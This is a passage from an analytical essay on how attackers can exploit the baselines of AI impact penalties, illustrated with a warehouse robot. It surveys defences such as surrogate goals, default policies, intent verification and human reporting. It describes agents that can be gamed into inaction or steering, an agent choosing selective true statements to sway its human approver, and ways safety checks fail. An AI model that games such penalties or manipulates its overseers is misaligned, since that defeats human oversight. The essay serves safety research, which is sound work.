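How long the deception lasts depends on whether the robot then stays idle. If the seven fake records concern the 12 caged crates, the robot stays idle and sees that they don't move. It now has 7 records of movement out of 10, which puts the chance of movement at 70%, so it goes back to work after sitting out one job. If the fake records concern the six reachable crates, the robot keeps working and never collects another record of what happens when it is idle, so the fakes can keep it moving crates for as long as it runs.

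## Which defences work, and what does each give up?

In most of these attacks, the robot loses points for something another person does or would do. The obvious defence is to stop penalising it for other people's behaviour. Other defences change the baseline, restrict the robot's own actions or involve a human. Nobody appears to have tested any of them against someone manipulating a baseline, so the warehouse results below come from reasoning rather than experiments. As before, an undisturbed delivery earns a net 9 points.

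### Not charging the agent for other people's reactions

In 2018, Turner looked for a way to penalize an agent for its own effects and nobody else's. He began with a person and an agent who each press buttons that have side effects. If the person's choices never depend on the agent, comparing the agent's plan with doing nothing is enough. But people change their minds when they see what an agent does. Turner therefore proposed a baseline in which the person behaves as though the agent had carried out its plan, while the agent actually does nothing:

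penalized effects = effects(H | M, M) − effects(H | M, ∅)

M is the agent's plan, H | M is what the person does after seeing that plan, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The subtraction removes every effect that appears in both worlds.

This defeats the tripwire threat because the attacker breaks the 12 objects in both worlds, so the damage cancels out and delivery nets 9. It also defeats the attacks with the caged and reachable crates. An attacker who sees the robot working leaves the crates alone, so they don't move in the baseline either.

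Turner noticed that if a person can break a vase only after the agent has pushed it within reach, the vase survives in the baseline and the agent is penalised for the person's decision. An attacker could exploit this by threatening to smash 12 glasses inside the parcel once it arrives. Turner's final version fixes this problem by comparing the plan one step at a time. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people.

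An attacker could also replace the person with a machine, such as a string that pulls over a shelf. One reader suggested extending the rule to any process that reacts to the agent. But a conveyor belt reacts when the agent puts a vase on it, so an agent that ignored all such reactions could break vases that way without penalty.

The larger drawback is scapegoating. Suppose six crates stand on the robot's short route, and an accomplice offers to smash them if the robot sounds its horn. If the robot is penalised for the damage, sounding the horn scores 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, so it prefers the detour, which scores 7. If it isn't penalised for other people's reactions, it sounds the horn and scores 9.

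Turner thought this trade-off might be fundamental. To prevent scapegoating, a designer has to penalize the agent for some of what people do, which gives it a reason to restrain them. He saw no way to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from happening to cause them to break one, unless the designer judges which kinds of influence are acceptable. One reader doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions would make it freeze them in place, since freezing them would itself be a large effect. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as impact without giving the agent a strong reason to offset.

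Turner guessed that a better rule, if one exists, might resemble the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. When an outcome needs every participant, each gets an equal share. The robot's penalty would then count half of the 12 objects in the tripwire threat, and delivery would net 3. The penalty would also count half of the six crates smashed at the robot's signal, so signalling would net 6 and the robot would take the detour.

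But an attacker could adjust the numbers. Threatening more than 18 objects would stop the robot again. And if smashing the crates took three accomplices as well as the robot, the robot's share would fall to 1.5 points, and sounding the horn would net 7.5.

### Ignoring only threats

A more selective robot would ignore only reactions people adopt to influence it. It would still count a colleague unpacking a parcel, but not an attacker breaking objects to stop a delivery.

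In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick drew this line by comparing what a person proposes to do with the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would otherwise have been, and an offer if it makes the consequences of agreeing better.

Stuart Armstrong gives more detailed conditions in *extortion and trade negotiations*. The target's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and worse for the target than the default. Carrying out the threat must leave both worse off than the default, and the extorter must prefer not to carry it out once the target has refused.

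The tripwire threat meets these conditions if breaking objects leaves the attacker worse off. The colleague's unpacking doesn't meet them, because the colleague wanted to unpack the parcel anyway. A robot that could apply the test would therefore ignore the attacker and still count the colleague's 12 items.

The robot would still be vulnerable to offers, such as a promise to repair 12 broken machines if it stays idle. If it refuses, the machines stay broken, which is no worse than the default, so the promise is not extortion and the robot still counts the lost repairs. An attacker could secretly break the machines and return later with the offer.

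Whether that is still an offer depends on the default. Nozick discussed a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with the usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Armstrong describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. That looks like blackmail, but it's less clear if they wandered into a shot of someone else, and even less clear if he tends to work where couples meet in secret. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he repeats that extortion and trade offers differ little apart from the "default point".

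A filter for threats therefore needs its own baseline, which an attacker can try to shift. For example, someone could break 12 objects every day for a month, then offer to stop whenever the robot stays idle. If the robot took the past month as the default, the filter would classify this threat as an offer.

One way to resist this is to ask what the person would do if they were sure the robot would never respond to incentives. An attacker who breaks things only to gain influence would then have no reason to break anything. But the robot would have to work out people's motives, and it would still treat somebody who enjoyed breaking things as an ordinary hazard.

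Researchers disagree about how much an impact measure should model other people. In comments on Vika's post, Koen Holtman argued that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals interact, so he wanted models that include at least two players. Turner thought the simplest workable design would only stop the AI from gaining much power, without tracking anyone else's. That may be enough to prevent accidents, but a robot can't recognize a threat without representing the person who makes it.

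Ignoring threats can also lead to large losses. If the attacker is 90% likely to follow through, a delivery worth 10 leads to an expected loss of 10.8 objects. The owner benefits overall only if the robot's refusal to give in discourages later threats.

### Giving attackers something harmless to threaten

Tobias Baumann addressed that damage in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). He proposed giving an agent an extra goal that means nothing to its owner, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened the owner can threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the threatener makes the sphere and nobody is hurt.

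For the warehouse robot, the surrogate could be worthless clay discs. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each disc that somebody smashes to influence it, the same as it loses for a glass. Threatening 12 discs would stop a delivery just as well as threatening 12 glasses. The attacker would have no reason to prefer the discs, so the designer might set the loss at 1.1 points per disc. An attacker could then stop a delivery by threatening nine discs instead of ten glasses, so the robot would be slightly easier to stop.

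The robot still gives in, so this defence does not prevent forced inaction or steering. Baumann acknowledged that the agent might still hand over resources. He also wanted the surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive as before, because threateners might punish the agent for adopting a goal that hurt them.

An ordinary impact penalty already makes the robot protect worthless objects, such as the 12 shuffled trays and the useless switches, but it does so even when nobody has made a threat. Baumann preferred a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. Such a goal again requires the agent to tell threats from trade.

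Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what appear to be the first experiments in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens a language-model agent's user, for example by threatening to spend $100 on hostile advertising. Each scenario had a counterpart in which the person threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. They wanted the agent to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

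Describing the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and answered the rewritten version in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, made the responses to the two kinds of threat slightly more alike but had more side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without any threat, fine-tuning changed the agent's behaviour by about 9%, compared with 1–5% for the three-step method.

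These agents had no impact penalty and could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues also stress that the threatener has to believe the agent has the surrogate goal. A published penalty formula might help convince the threatener, since anyone could check how many points a clay disc was worth.

### A default policy that does useful work

A designer could replace the null action with a default policy instead of changing how the robot treats other people. A person could write this policy, or the robot could learn it. Researchers have proposed this mainly for safety, but a default that does useful work would also limit what an attacker can achieve.

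Suppose the warehouse robot's default policy is to deliver the parcel by the detour. If the attacker breaks 12 objects whenever the parcel arrives, those objects also break in the baseline, so the threat doesn't change the robot's choice. The attacker could instead break them only when the robot departs from its default. The short route would then score 10 − 12 = −2, while the detour would score 10 − 2 = 8, because following the default carries no penalty. The attacker can therefore steer the robot onto the detour but can't stop it from delivering the parcel.

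*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a rough idea of how useful a cautious default can be. In one test, a coding agent could always fall back on a quick, minimal repair. It solved 12.0% of the software problems when it used only those repairs and 29.0% when it always chose its most thorough repair. But 55.0% of those thorough choices contained a deliberately planted vulnerability, and none of the minimal ones did. Such an agent would still do some work if an attacker forced it back to its default.

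The drawback is that the robot receives no penalty for damage the default also causes. If the default driver usually clips six crates, the robot can smash the same six without penalty. It also ignores the 12 objects that the attacker breaks when the parcel arrives, although the owner still loses them. Anyone who can influence the examples from which the robot learns its default can also change what counts as normal.

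A useful default also changes the baseline's purpose. In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should distinguish good baselines from bad ones, since "what happens anyway" is sometimes a pedestrian's death. Vika replied that the baseline only filters out effects the agent didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. A designer who writes a default policy accepts that work in return for some protection.

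Chen gives each kind of action its own default. Making a trade is compared with making a practice trade, and deleting a database table is compared with only recording the proposal to delete it. Each default keeps the purpose of the action while committing the agent to as little as possible. This makes it harder to poison every comparison through one null action, but an attacker can still add harm to the real action by reacting to it.

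### Restarting the comparison, or removing it

Resetting the inaction baseline after each reward was meant to solve a different problem. Under a stepwise baseline, an agent can have no reason to prevent harm that its earlier actions set in motion. Vika's example is a car that must accelerate to reach its destination and will then roll through a red light into a pedestrian unless it brakes. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the car for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the baseline includes the collision, so braking may add a penalty. In the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the car has a reason to brake.

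Restarting that baseline at each reward keeps the reason to brake but removes the reason to undo a finished task. After the robot pulls the eight boxes away from the baling press and earns its 10 points, the baseline restarts with the boxes safe. Pushing them back would now lose the robot 8 points instead of saving it 8, so it leaves them alone.

The reset doesn't help with threats that take effect before the reward arrives, so the tripwire and the caged crates still stop a delivery. With 12 boxes on the pallet, the robot still incurs a penalty of 12 when the baseline restarts and earns a reward of only 10, so it doesn't attempt the rescue.

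An attacker may also be able to choose when the reset happens. Suppose the robot has left a gate open and plans to close it after handing over the parcel, but an accomplice collects the parcel early. The reward resets the baseline while the gate is open, so the robot no longer has a reason to go back and close it. This works only if the robot doesn't expect the early collection, because otherwise it would close the gate first.

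Vika also discusses an idea that would hinder attackers who rely on timing. The designer picks a random number N, simulates N steps of the agent's plan and N steps of doing nothing, and compares the results. An attacker who planned to remove 12 objects for a single step would no longer know which step mattered. If N could be anything from 1 to 100, the expected penalty would be 0.12 points instead of 12. This defence requires a complete model of the environment and doesn't help with objects that stay broken.

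A more drastic defence is to remove the comparison with the null action. One commenter on Armstrong's subagent work considered this for AUP. The agent would then be penalised for how well it could pursue its other goals, regardless of what would have happened if it had done nothing, so an attacker could no longer exploit what happens when it is idle. But the commenter thought the agent would try to stop people from becoming too good at those goals. Turner agreed it would if it could observe everything, but thought the idea might be decent if it couldn't.

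In the warehouse, deleting the comparison would make theft easier. Under ordinary AUP, giving away the key to the locked cage adds 10 points to the robot's penalty unless it expects the key back. Without the comparison, giving away the key lowers the penalty by 10, so the robot would hand it to anyone who asked.

### Checking that each action serves the task

Turner's intent verification, which rules out actions that don't help the agent achieve its own goal, would stop several kinds of steering. Moving six crates for an attacker doesn't help deliver a parcel, nor does rebuilding a blockade behind it or pushing rescued boxes back towards a press.

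An attacker could get around the rule by making the favour part of the task. If somebody opens a gate on the robot's route in return for a key, handing over the key does help with the delivery.

Intent verification could make it easier to force an agent into inaction. Without it, the robot could unhook the string tied to a shelf of glasses for 1.5 points and then make its delivery. But the string doesn't block the route, so removing it helps only by avoiding a penalty. Intent verification is meant to forbid that sort of action, so the robot would stay where it was.

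Armstrong objected that the rule can't separate honest caution from cheating. Suppose an agent's goal is to make coffee, and a careful plan includes stepping around a baby. If the goal doesn't mention the baby, that step makes the plan slightly worse at producing coffee. Every cautious plan contains steps like this if it is broken down finely enough, so a rule against them would also forbid caution.

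Turner replied that a cautious step can still be better than doing nothing, and that an agent that crushed the baby might be shut off. Armstrong answered that avoiding the baby would then be the best plan for making coffee, so the example would no longer show that the rule permits a safer but less effective plan. Turner invited suggestions for relaxing the rule.

He also described a coarser version, in which the agent chooses only between doing nothing and the plan that best achieves its goal. He didn't think it made much sense to work at that level. One reason may be that this choice can exclude a better plan. In the warehouse with six crates on the short route, the robot could smash them for a net score of 3 or stay idle for 0, but it couldn't take the detour, which would score 7.

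Another reader asked whether intent verification would make an agent wait until the last possible moment, because acting now is no better than being able to act later. Turner agreed that it would in fully predictable environments, but he didn't expect such cases to be common. If an agent did wait, an attacker would only need to block it briefly at the end.

### Limiting what the agent itself does

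All of these defences still make the agent's choice depend on a forecast of the world. A designer could instead restrict the agent's own acts, for instance by forbidding the robot to strike, drop or crush anything. The robot's choice would then not depend on whether an attacker plans to break 12 objects or on what would happen if the robot stood idle.

This also handles the case where the press is about to crush six crates. The robot may not drive into the crates, whether or not the press will crush them anyway, so it takes the detour. None of the three baselines made it do so when the press was due within three steps.

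*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a system with penalties of this kind. Experts in the field and ethics specialists together rate each policy violation, for example from 1 to 3, with 3 the most serious. The agent weighs these penalties against other considerations, such as how long a plan takes.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) offers indirect evidence that rules make an agent harder to influence. In its simulated rescue missions, agents lost time when they crossed a hazardous area. When the researchers removed this time penalty, the performance of agents that crossed such areas changed substantially, while that of rule-following agents changed comparatively little. If changing the penalty for an action barely affects a rule-following agent, an attacker who changes that penalty should have less influence over the agent. But the experiment had no attacker and no impact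 penalty.

The designer now has to list the forbidden acts, which brings back the problem that impact penalties were meant to solve. Without crushing a vase itself, the robot might place one on a belt that carries it to destruction. It might also sound its horn for the accomplice who smashes the crates. To forbid both, the designer would have to decide which later events count as the robot's doing.

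An attacker can still use obstacles. If the robot may not push anything, one box in a narrow aisle will turn it back, and a box in every aisle will stop it. Boxes are more visible than a threat, and the attacker has to place them, but can do so without knowing anything about the robot's penalty.

### Reporting a sudden change to a human

A person could often spot an attack that the penalty formula can't distinguish from an accident. An ordinary delivery has a forecast penalty of 1, so the robot might stop and send a report whenever the forecast exceeds 3. The tripwire threat raises the forecast to 13, so the robot would stop. Its report could name the 12 objects and the event that would break them, so the owner would know where to look.

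The person must also be able to waive the penalty. Otherwise the robot would report the threat, receive permission to continue and prefer to stay idle anyway, because delivery would still score −3.

A small attack could stay below the threshold. One extra changed object can steer the robot between two equally good routes, and it raises the forecast only from 1 to 2. An attack that hides harm lowers the forecast instead. When the attacker sets the press under the inaction baseline, the penalty for driving through the crates drops from 7 to 1. The robot would therefore have to report sudden drops in the forecast as well.

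Attackers could also exploit the time this takes. If a person needs ten minutes to check a report, 48 false alarms would fill an eight-hour day. The robot would stand idle during the checks, and staff who stopped reading the reports carefully would be easier to fool with a real attack.

Chen's design includes a formal version of this check. The agent starts with a risk budget. Before each action, the system calculates a cautious upper estimate of the added risk. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the agent acts and the system subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a human.

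An action's estimated risk stays deducted from the budget even if nothing goes wrong. With a budget of 20, the agent could take 20 actions with an estimated risk of 1 each. If an attacker's threats raised the estimate to 5 per action, the budget would cover only four actions, even if the attacker never carried out a threat.

### What recent safety guarantees assume about attackers

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 come with mathematical guarantees, but these don't cover an outsider who leaves the agent intact and threatens to break things. Nayebi considers adversaries who overwrite the agent's values. He proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

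Nayebi's single-step null action leaves the world exactly as it is, so an attacker can't change that baseline by promising to move crates if the agent stays idle. A tripwire threat could still have a strong effect, because the design ranks low impact above the task. The weights must satisfy

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) · α₅

α₄ is the weight on low impact and α₅ the weight on the task. Task rewards lie between −B and B, and |c_min| is the smallest nonzero impact the agent can measure. If B is 10 and the smallest impact is 0.05, low impact must have more than 400 times the weight of the task. Even the smallest measurable impact then outweighs the largest possible gain from the task.

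The agent in that setting always waits for a person's approval, which gives that person a chance to see through the threat. But the agent also chooses what to tell them. It can't lie, but if a refusal would keep its measured impact at zero, it has a reason to pick the true statement most likely to lead to one. This is a deduction from the ranking, and Nayebi doesn't discuss such a case.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves a limit on violations that holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of situations. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless in every situation, so the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker makes deferring or doing nothing dangerous. In tests with text-based games, the researchers counted only violations that the agent could have avoided. That is fair to an agent with no good options, but an attacker could keep harm out of the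 count by making every option bad.

Chen's design also stops an operator from lowering the charge by splitting one risky action into several small ones, because the total stays the same within a defined boundary, such as one company and one type of action. It offers no comparable protection against an outsider who wants to raise the charge.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* makes a simpler change by penalizing only negative effects relative to the stepwise baseline. This change would leave the tripwire threat in place.

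### Defences against each attack

In the table, D marks a deduction from published definitions, and P marks a published argument or result. No entry comes from testing a defence against an attack on a baseline.

| Defence | Forced inaction | Steering | Hidden harm | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore other people's reactions | Stops threats by people (D) | Stops threats by people (D) | Makes harm through others easier (P) | Responsibility for what the agent gets others to do (P) |
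| Ignore only threats | Stops recognized threats, but not offers (D) | Same (D) | Little effect (D) | Needs a disputed default of its own (P) |
| Surrogate goals | Agent may still give in (P) | Agent may still give in (P) | Little effect (D) | Some extra vulnerability if the surrogate is the easier target (D) |
| Useful default policy | Agent falls back on useful work (D) | Attacker can push it towards the default (D) | Damage the default also causes is free (D) | Human input for each environment (P) |
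| Reset after each reward | Little effect (D) | Stops the agent undoing a rewarded rescue (D) | Can erase the reason to repair earlier effects (D) | Depends on rare, well-timed rewards (P) |
| Delete the baseline term | Idle-world threats fail (D) | Agent gives away abilities (D) | Makes theft easier (D) | Agent may hold people back (P) |
| Intent verification | Can block the agent's countermeasures (D) | Stops unrelated favours (D) | Meant to stop evasion, but disputed (P) | May forbid cautious plans (P) |
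| Limits on the agent's acts | Stops threats, but not obstacles (D) | Same (D) | Stops direct damage only (D) | Designer must list the forbidden acts (D) |
| Report to a human | Exposes large threats (D) | Misses small changes (D) | Works only if falls also trigger reports (D) | Staff time and delays (D) |
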